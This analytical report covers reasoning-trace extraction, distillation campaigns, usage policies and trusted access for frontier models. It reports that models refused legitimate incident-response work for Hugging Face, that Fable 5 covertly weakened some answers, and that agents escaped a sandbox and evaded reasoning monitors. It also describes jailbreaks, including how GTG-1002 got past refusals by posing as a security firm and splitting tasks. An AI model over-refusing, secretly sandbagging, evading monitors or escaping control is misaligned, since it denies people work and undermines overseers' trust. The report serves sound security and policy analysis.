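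Encryption protects the reasoning block while the customer holds it, but the model must be able to read the reasoning and can repeat what it reads. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers found in an August 2026 paper that they could extract the content of these blocks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they could not repeat this after telling the providers. OpenAI also dealt with a real extraction campaign in July and says that nobody broke the encryption itself.

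Providers have since restricted where a block can be used. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, the API discards earlier reasoning if the customer's software edits the conversation history, switches to an older model, or changes the account or organisation. The rule about editing stops someone from placing old reasoning in a new context designed to make the model reveal it. It may also affect an honest developer who shortens old messages to save money, because the model then loses the reasoning that followed those messages.

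OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to check prompts and outputs. A model can leak its reasoning outside its answer, such as in the instructions it sends to another program. Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI still needed more checks on tools. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that by November, output classifiers were scanning these instructions before they reached the customer's software.

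### What a student gains from exact traces

Restrictions like these are worthwhile only if student models learn noticeably more from the hidden reasoning than from what customers can already see. OpenAI tested this in an internal study of computer security skills, published in November 2026.

The researchers started every training run from the same pretrained student model. The baseline training used the final answers, reasoning summaries and records of the teacher's tool use that a customer normally sees. They compared this with training that included the teacher's exact reasoning traces. According to O'Shei, the training material came from coding and defensive security work. The study therefore tests OpenAI's claim that harmless answers can teach skills useful to attackers.

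The students first learned to reproduce the teacher's text (supervised fine-tuning), then went through a short period of reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the students with exact traces generally did better on security tests. After reinforcement learning, the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. An inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use on a problem. This suggests that the advantage shrank or disappeared at lower budgets.

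Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the gap because it lets a student model learn some of what the traces teach without them. It is less clear why the gap lasted at higher budgets. Exact traces may teach a student to reason at length, and so to make better use of extra computation, while summaries show it only a shortened version of that reasoning.

The result gives providers qualified support for withholding traces. A copier who trains only on visible content gets a weaker student at first, but can recover some of the loss through reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and suitable practice problems. A well-funded developer has both. OpenAI did only light reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have closed the gap, or widened it if the students trained on traces had more to build on.

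The advantage at higher budgets could still matter a great deal for misuse, because someone looking for a valuable flaw in well-protected software can let a model work on it for a long time. A criminal who wants quick, cheap results from thousands of small attacks would gain less from a student model trained on reasoning traces.

The baseline students learned from answers that any customer can collect, so hiding the reasoning does not prevent copying through those answers or remove any dangerous ability they convey. In a hypothetical case where a student got 80% of the possible gain from visible content, perfect protection of the traces would prevent only the remaining 20%. Some such division applies to every measurement of reasoning extraction.

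OpenAI has an interest in the result because it supports a practice the company had already adopted. Outsiders can't repeat the study with the same teacher because they don't have its traces. They could run a similar experiment with an open-weight teacher, whose reasoning anyone can collect, but the results might not show how much a student would learn from a stronger model.

### OpenAI's extraction test

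OpenAI also measured how often attackers could obtain the reasoning, using automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, the test was black-box, meaning that the attackers could not see inside the system, and the results of six attacker models were pooled. Some attacks targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and others targeted reasoning from the current one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from OpenAI's success rates, assuming that attempts are independent.

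| Reasoning attacked | Success, GPT-6 Astra with original guardrails | Success, GPT-6.2 Astra with updated guardrails | Attempts per success, before | Attempts per success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1.9 | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 111 |

The changes cut the success rate 60-fold for a copier who always chose the easier target. Before the changes, that target was reasoning from an earlier request, where 54.0% of attempts succeeded. Afterwards, it was reasoning from the current request, where 0.9% succeeded. Collecting 100,000 traces would have taken this copier about 185,000 attempts before the changes and 11 million afterwards. Success on earlier requests fell 270-fold, to 0.2%, but a copier would have switched to the current request.

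These rates would be poor protection against someone who needed only one dangerous answer, but someone copying a model needs many traces, and 11 million attempts would be expensive and hard to hide.

The pooled figure may hide differences between attackers, as average jailbreak rates can. If all six attacker models made the same number of attempts and five always failed, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2% of the time. A copier would want to use the most successful method, so its success rate matters more than the average when judging a defence against copying.

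OpenAI compared one model with its original guardrails to a newer model with updated ones, so the test does not show how much each change contributed. The improvement could come from better refusals, better classifiers or the new rules about where reasoning can be used. The cause affects how long the improvement is likely to last. A rule that discards reasoning whenever the account changes does not depend on a model's judgment, so clever wording should not get around it. Refusals and classifiers can fail on unfamiliar wording, and a later model may be worse at refusing, as GPT-6.2 at first was with jailbreaks.

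OpenAI also used its own automated attackers. These can try many more approaches than a human team, but they may all miss the same weaknesses, and a rival developer with thousands of accounts might find something they missed. A copier, however, may not know whether the model has revealed its real reasoning or made up a plausible substitute, whereas OpenAI can compare whatever an attacker obtains with the original.

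### Anthropic's defences

In October 2026, Anthropic reported on extraction by real attackers on its live service. The report compares extraction before and after the changes Anthropic had introduced over the preceding weeks.

Some of the changes limit how traces can be moved, much as OpenAI's do. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't alter certain parts of the earlier conversation, according to KultureGeek. Older models with weaker guardrails can't read traces from the newer ones. Only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because the limit on altering conversations applies only to new accounts, existing customers don't have to change their software at once, but older accounts could become more valuable to resellers.

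Anthropic also trained two classifiers to recognise open and indirect attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune describes them as a two-stage system, which may resemble the cascade that Anthropic built against weapons-related jailbreaks. Internal and external testers attacked the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. It also bans accounts that it links to copying campaigns.

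Anthropic calls the system "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", as quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in some of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Someone trying to copy the model with a comparable method could use it millions of times, and Anthropic would then depend on noticing the volume of requests.

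The company says the classifiers have a false positive rate below 0.1%. The errors probably most affect developers whose work involves asking a model to explain its earlier decisions, because their requests resemble extraction. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers also had to adapt their software to the new limits.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only where it estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1%. The charge makes failed copying attempts expensive. In a hypothetical example where each blocked request costs 2 cents and a copier succeeds in 1% of attempts, each trace would cost about $2 in blocked requests, and 100,000 traces would cost about $200,000. An honest customer who sent 10,000 requests and had 0.1% of them wrongly blocked would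 pay only 20 cents, but KultureGeek expects that an innocent customer may find the policy hard to accept. The provider also earns money from its own mistakes, which weakens its incentive to fix them.

Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Giving up that revenue makes it unlikely that the campaign against copiers is only for show, although a company might well do so to protect a more valuable product.

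### What the 90 to 99% counts

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its methods have cut the data "harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%", measured in reasoning tokens. Some news reports wrongly described this as a fall in the number of attacks, but copiers could have made more attempts and obtained less from each. The range is wide, because a copier gets ten times as much data after a 90% reduction as after a 99% one.

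Anthropic can count only what it recognises. Copiers do not identify themselves, so the company has to infer which accounts belong to them and which of their requests succeeded. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, accordingly writes of "suspected" extraction. Suppose copiers really extract *E*₀ tokens before a change and *E*₁ afterwards, and the provider detects a share *s*₀ of the extraction before and *s*₁ afterwards. The provider sees the ratio

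*R* = *s*₁*E*₁ / *s*₀*E*₀,

while the true ratio is

*E*₁ / *E*₀ = *R* × *s*₀ / *s*₁.

The percentage change in detected extraction equals the true percentage change only if the provider detects the same share of extraction before and after it protects hidden reasoning. The table shows the true change in a hypothetical case where the provider detected 90% of extraction beforehand.

| Share detected after the change | True change if the provider measures a 99% fall | True change if the provider measures a 90% fall |
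|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% fall | 90% fall |
| 30% | 97% fall | 70% fall |
| 5% | 82% fall | 80% rise |

The share of attacks that a provider detects could easily drop. When it blocks the attacks it recognises, those that continue tend to be ones it does not recognise, and copiers have a strong incentive to find more of them. An attempt that gets past the classifiers may also go uncounted, and the same failure would then expose the data and make the defence look better. The measured fall can instead understate the true one. If Anthropic's new methods raised its detection rate from 45% to 90%, a measured fall of 90% would mean a true fall of 95%.

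Even if detection had become modestly worse, the reduction would still be large, so the figure is reasonable evidence that Anthropic stopped most of the extraction it knew about. The company could estimate how much extraction it misses by having people, preferably outsiders, run test extraction campaigns. KultureGeek notes that the published results are not an independent audit.

Even an accurate count would cover only Anthropic's own platform, and a copier whom Anthropic blocks may turn to another provider. Some copiers also buy conversation logs from people with legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). No classifier can spot these purchases, because the original conversations were genuine. Hiding the reasoning helps here, because a customer who never sees the full trace cannot sell a readable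 copy of it.

The effect of a 90 to 99% reduction in traces depends on how much data the student model needs. A campaign that would have collected 10 million traces would still get between 100,000 and 1 million. Jiang trained his students on only 10,000 answers, although a developer trying to match a leading model would want far more. Copiers could also limit the loss by concentrating their remaining successful attempts on the skills they value most.

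RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or substantially reduce the quality of the resulting models. That is plausible as long as building the same abilities independently costs more than distillation. The defences may still delay copying, but Anthropic acknowledges, according to Clubic, that it does not know how long they will remain effective against new distillation techniques.

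### What customers and auditors lose

O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what a model did during a long task. He accepts that a model's reasoning is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. A model that has misunderstood an instruction to clear out old files might write down its plan several steps before it deletes anything. A customer who could read the plan might stop the model in time, instead of learning of the mistake from the deletion.

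An outside auditor faces a similar problem. If a model behaves well in a test, the auditor may want to know whether that was because it accepted the rules or because it suspected it was being tested. Its actions could be identical in both cases. A summary of its reasoning might mention the suspicion, but the auditor would have to trust the provider's system not to leave it out.

OpenAI in effect inspects the reasoning on its customers' behalf. In *Path to Astra*, it describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop activity that looks suspect. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, its programming tool, may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task running through the API stops. This gives customers some of the protection they would get from reading the reasoning themselves, which many would not have done.

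OpenAI does not know everything its customers want. Its classifiers look for unauthorised behaviour, but a model that pays the wrong invoice may be acting within its permissions. The customer's accountant could spot the error in the reasoning if it were visible, but OpenAI's monitor would be unlikely to flag it. OpenAI also warns that its monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, and a developer who can't see the reasoning will find it harder to work out why a task stopped.

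OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where it had instructed them to try. OpenAI says that keeping reasoning open to monitoring is a core goal of its research. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports that the newer model is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Thezvi concludes that the monitors may soon have little value where they matter most, though he thinks they can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they cover both reasoning and actions.

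Both supporters and critics of hiding reasoning can cite this finding. If models can reason without revealing their intentions, customers lose less when a provider hides the text. But they also have less cause to rely on a provider whose monitor reads the same text, and more cause to want several independent people to read it.

A provider could show full traces to vetted customers and auditors under a trusted access scheme, much as the *Answer-then-Edit* proposal gives authorised users the original reasoning. An auditor might need only a few hundred traces, which would be of little use for training a rival model. But a large business that wanted to inspect every task would accumulate millions of traces, the kind of logs that copiers try to buy.

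## Usage rules, access checks and bans in practice

A provider that wanted to show full reasoning traces only to vetted customers would have to decide whom to trust and what those customers may do. Providers already make such decisions about hacking and biology. They set limits in their usage rules, let some vetted users exceed those limits, and ban users who break the rules.

### What the rules forbid

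OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026; version effective from 20 November), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) cover many of the same harms, but in very different levels of detail. Google's rules on regions and competing models are in a separate contract for developers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (April 2025 version).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
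|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones | No developing, designing or testing weapons, writing targeting software or arming drones | No clause names weapons, but content must not facilitate terrorism, violence or illegal activity |
| Cyberattack | No breaching or damaging another's system | No finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's permission, and no malware | No content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of infrastructure |
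| Region | No clause in the usage policies | No using or supplying Claude outside supported regions | Developers may use the API only in available regions |
| Training other models | No training of models meant to replace OpenAI's | No training of any AI model on outputs without permission | No developing models that compete with the service |

The OpenAI and Anthropic bans on weapons cover lawful work too. An engineer at a licensed arms manufacturer who asked Claude to help design a missile would break Anthropic's rules, but it is less clear that the same request would break Google's. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows carefully selected government bodies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design weapons, conduct domestic surveillance or carry out malicious hacking. OpenAI requires national security users to get its approval first.

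Anthropic's rules on computer security allow a user to look for flaws in a server only if its owner has agreed. The model does the same work with or without that permission, and a prompt rarely contains proof of it, so anyone can claim to have it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) describes changes to these rules that took effect on 15 September 2025, after the company's models had become much better at doing long tasks on their own.

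OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation. Outside researchers who test a hosted model's guardrails without the provider's consent therefore risk losing access.

Regional rules limit where people may use a model, regardless of purpose. Anthropic's rule also covers anyone who supplies access to others, so a reseller breaks it along with its customers. OpenAI's usage policies have no such clause, but from November any business that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval. An app that only uses a model for one of its features does not need approval. Proxy networks exist partly to get around such rules.

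Google's and OpenAI's clauses on training cover rivals and substitutes, whereas Anthropic's covers any AI model. Taken literally, it would forbid a shop to train a small spam filter on Claude's answers without permission. OpenAI's *Business terms*, an earlier contract, expressly allowed customers to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell the models.

OpenAI's November rules also forbid customers to use its models to create training tasks or practice environments for a substitute model, or to score and select that model's training data. This covers copiers who use the teacher model only to set problems for the student, a method that many laboratory defences would miss. The rules apply even to someone who prepares the material but does not train the substitute.

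Customers may still use OpenAI's models to evaluate other models, for example by comparing their own model's answers with OpenAI's, but they may not later train a substitute on OpenAI's answers. OpenAI can see the requests for those answers in its logs, but not whether a customer later trains on them.

### Whether courts would enforce the training clause

A provider can close a suspected copier's account without going to court. Winning damages or a court order to withdraw the student model would be much harder. The provider would first have to show that the student model's developer had agreed to its terms. That is fairly easy if the developer used its own account, but a developer that bought answers from a reseller may have no contract with the provider. OpenAI's new rules forbid customers from doing this work for another party. That could give OpenAI a claim against the reseller, but not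 necessarily against the developer.

The provider would then have to prove that the developer trained on its outputs. Account logs can show who collected the outputs but not what happened to them afterwards, and provenance marks and descent tests were too unreliable in laboratory experiments to prove that a developer had trained on them. The provider would also have to quantify its losses. If the developer were abroad, the provider might need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

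Even a proven breach of contract might not win the case, because other laws can override a contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* banned reverse engineering only as far as the law allowed. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed claims that a data company had broken a social network's terms by collecting public posts, partly because it held that copyright law should govern such copying. A developer accused of copying a model's answers might make a similar argument, though the answers may have no copyright protection because no human wrote them. The comparison is imperfect because the posts were public, while a model's answers go to a customer who has accepted the terms.

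By the end of 2025, none of the three providers had publicly won a ruling against a developer for training a rival model on the provider's outputs. The clause against such training gives a provider clear grounds for a ban, but its value in court is uncertain.

### Identity checks and trusted access

A trusted access scheme has to establish both who a user is and why they want a restricted ability. When OpenAI considers an exception to its usage rules, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require a written agreement, and the exception covers only the approved use. Anthropic takes applications for its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program, which can adjust the safeguards for eligible users.

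OpenAI announced in late 2025 that it was preparing a trusted access programme for security work. Its models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores rose from 27% with a model from August 2025 to 76% with one from November.

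By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for computer security in its own safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gave different users different levels of access.

OpenAI gave full access first to alpha testers, who include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. It declined to name them, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The company planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model was suitably calibrated.

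Anthropic had divided access in a similar way in June, when it released one underlying model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

| Version | Who can use it | Help with computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, higher-risk accounts | Users whom OpenAI considers more likely to misuse it | Refuses a broader range of requests than for other users |
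| Astra, ordinary accounts | General users | Advanced work restricted |
| Astra, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders, after the alpha test | Advanced defensive work |
| Astra, alpha test | A small group chosen by OpenAI | Full abilities |
| Claude Fable 5 | General users | Harmful and many ambiguous requests blocked |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Fewer safeguards |

With trusted access through Daybreak Blue, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Limiting this ability to vetted accounts greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but makes each vetting decision more important. Someone who stole a Glasswing partner's account would face fewer safeguards than a member of the public.

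Vetting may also favour large organisations, because a bank's security department can document its work more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, though both may need to find flaws before criminals do. The provider's own interests could also affect whom it approves. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales for defensive security a critical source of revenue, so it has a financial reason to approve customers as well as a safety reason to turn some away.

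### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required the company to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

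*Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. A query at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time succeeded, and one at 6:59 failed.

The government acted in large part because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Because there was no nationality check, a restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for all users. Checking customers' locations would not have solved the problem, because many foreign nationals live in the United States.

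Anthropic says the bypass revealed nothing especially dangerous. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it names, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already get. However, the tests do not show what else someone could have obtained with the same technique, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

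Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak might get an answer to a request within the margin without reaching the dangerous abilities beyond it, and Anthropic puts the Amazon bypass in this category. The distinction is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot judge how serious a jailbreak is only by whether it produced an answer the provider meant to block.

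Anthropic is therefore drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. A technique that gave experts a new ability, worked on the first try and was already public would be much more serious. An agreed scale might help a government and a provider judge how serious a jailbreak is before they cut off every customer.

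The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure does not cover new techniques. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

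### What threat reports reveal

Providers publish threat reports about misuse they have found on their services, and these cover different dangers from most red-team tests. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists eight case studies. Three concern scams, four concern covert influence operations, and one concerns what OpenAI calls "virtual targeting". None has a heading about biological or chemical weapons, a main subject of red-team tests. Perhaps few people try to use the models for such weapons, or perhaps the guardrails stop them. OpenAI may also have missed such cases or chosen not to publish them.

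In some cases, serious harm occurs before the provider acts. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The company banned the accounts, built a classifier to look for similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

Other reports explain how attackers got around a refusal. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2025 that a China-linked hacker had asked the company's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but became more helpful when the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition. Guardrails have difficulty handling this excuse because people who give it are often telling the truth.

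### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A similar pretence worked on a larger scale in a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The company's expanded rules on hacking happened to take effect around the time it detected the campaign. A usage policy was unlikely to deter the group, since breaking into the targets' computers was already a crime.

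The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code that could carry out much of an attack with little supervision. To get past the model's refusals, they told it they were a legitimate security firm using it for defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless without the full context, much as Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory.

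Claude then inspected the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected login details and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

At the campaign's peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. This pattern is much easier to see across an account's activity than in a single prompt. In the ten days after noticing the activity, Anthropic investigated the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its detection and classifiers. These steps may have protected other targets, but they could not undo the successful break-ins.

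The model's mistakes also slowed the attackers. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Providers cannot rely on this protection, because later models are likely to make fewer such mistakes.

The case is strong evidence that real attackers can get past refusals by lying about having permission and splitting their work into parts. The evidence on how much the model contributed is weaker, because the 80 to 90% estimate comes from Anthropic and outsiders do not have the logs. Some security researchers criticised the company for not publishing technical traces of the attack, which would have let others check its account and look for the same group on their own systems.

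### How much misuse goes unseen

Threat reports cannot establish what share of misuse providers catch. A provider that describes 20 operations may have found 20 out of 25 or 20 out of 20,000. If the number rises the following year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more. Providers choose which cases to describe and have reasons to prefer those in which they eventually stopped the attacker. They may also leave out cases that would embarrass a customer, interfere with a police investigation or teach others how to evade detection.

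A ban is also a poor measure of success, because the user may have opened another account, moved to a different provider or downloaded an open-weight model. To find out, investigators would have to look beyond the provider's own logs and follow the same people elsewhere, for example by checking whether their fake websites were still running or whether new victims reported the same methods. A provider can do some of this with help from other companies and the police.

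### Legitimate users who were refused help

The best-documented case of a defender being refused help from AI followed the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible, and it wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

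Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

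The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen login details in the log never left the company's systems.

Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back with its stricter classifier less than two weeks before Hugging Face began responding to the attack. The classifier's larger safety margin may have contributed to the refusals, although Hugging Face does not say which guardrail caused them. Opus, an older model, also refused much of the work.

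The attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the defenders. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the attack, but it had been testing the agents without them. Hugging Face warns of a similar imbalance whenever an attacker uses a jailbroken or unrestricted model while the victim relies on a guarded one. The company does not oppose guardrails on hosted models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an incident.

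Many smaller businesses would lack the equipment or expertise to do that. A trusted access scheme could help them if they joined in advance, but a business that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday may not be able to wait for approval. One incident also cannot show how often guardrails get in defenders' way, and people who got the help they needed have less reason to write about it. OpenAI expects Astra's extra checks to cause interruptions, which may affect defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

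When Anthropic released Fable 5, the system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. For biology and computer security, by contrast, it openly passed blocked requests to a less powerful model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That would be 3,000 requests a day on a service that receives 10 million.

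A hidden restriction is harder to evade, because a user who doesn't notice it has no reason to reword the request. But an honest researcher might spend days looking for a fault in an experiment when the problem was the model's bad advice. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and agreed to make the limits visible, though it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

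Losing an account usually harms a user more than having a request blocked. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access, suspend them or ban them, and it says that a blocked request does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. Google warns on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account. For someone who keeps years of email and photographs there, a mistaken restriction could do far more damage than losing access to a chatbot.

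Google and OpenAI both let users appeal. The doctoral student in Hong Kong and the man who examined Samsung televisions, described earlier, both say that a provider wrongly restricted them, but two cases do not show how common such errors are. Appeals data would give only a rough estimate. If a provider banned 100,000 accounts, received 5,000 appeals and restored 500 accounts, it would have admitted to mistakes in 0.5% of all bans but 10% of appealed bans.

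The true error rate could lie between those figures, because wrongly banned users are probably more likely to appeal than people who broke the rules. It could also be higher than 10% if the provider rejects valid appeals. To measure it properly, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

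## Distillation campaigns observed since 2024

Threat reports also cover copying, and providers publish fuller counts of it than of most other misuse. Public accusations began in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI каже, що китайська DeepSeek незаконно використала її ШІ-моделі* (2025), OpenAI gave no concrete evidence at the time, though it and its partner Microsoft had blocked several accounts in 2024 that they linked to DeepSeek.

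Detailed figures on distillation campaigns came in 2026. Anthropic reported on three Chinese developers in February. In June, it told the US Senate that Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Anthropic's models, according to Caixin Global. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling this the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven developers in September. Around the end of that month, OpenAI described a campaign against its own models.

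In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer, and a dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities targeted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | – | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Reasoning, coding, operating a computer, vision | Anthropic, February |
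| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | – | Coding, using tools | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | Up to June 2026 | – | About 25,000 | – | Anthropic, June, through Caixin Global |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning | Anthropic, September |
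| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, computer security | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding, conversation | Anthropic, September |
| People linked to Moonshot, perhaps others | July 2026 | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 on those days | Hidden reasoning | OpenAI, through The Tribune |

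The two Alibaba entries probably overlap, so adding them would count some activity twice. The September total also includes activity from July, after Anthropic had gone to the Senate. The account counts differ more, perhaps because 25,000 includes every account Alibaba used and lost over several months, while 3,500 is the figure for the busiest time.

DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold between the two reports, even though the later figure covers only two weeks. DeepSeek may have copied much more, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. A change in how DeepSeek used Claude could also explain part of the increase.

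### What the companies did with the answers

Anthropic found that Moonshot had been sending its customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model but saw Claude's answers. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used certain programming tools. Xiaomi used its own model to answer customers, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data.

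The customers probably did not know that another company was receiving their data. One of them worked with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, and his requests to DeepSeek exposed working login details for a government database. Anthropic presents such cases as a breach of the customers' privacy. They also show how closely Anthropic reads traffic it suspects, including messages from people who never agreed to its terms.

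An exchange is therefore not necessarily a training example. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges served paying customers, and the companies may never have trained on them. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary assistant to build its training systems, which could have helped it without any distillation.

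### How providers identify a campaign

The provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. Related accounts may repeat the same form of prompt, as with the data-analysis prompt that Anthropic received in tens of thousands of variations. They may also share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. Anthropic found all three signs in DeepSeek's traffic and concluded that the company was spreading requests over many accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

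Signs such as shared payment cards link accounts to one another but don't identify the developer behind them. If a reseller pays for 5,000 accounts with the same few cards, the cards identify only the reseller, whose customers may include several developers and thousands of ordinary programmers. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent requests through some of the accounts Alibaba used.

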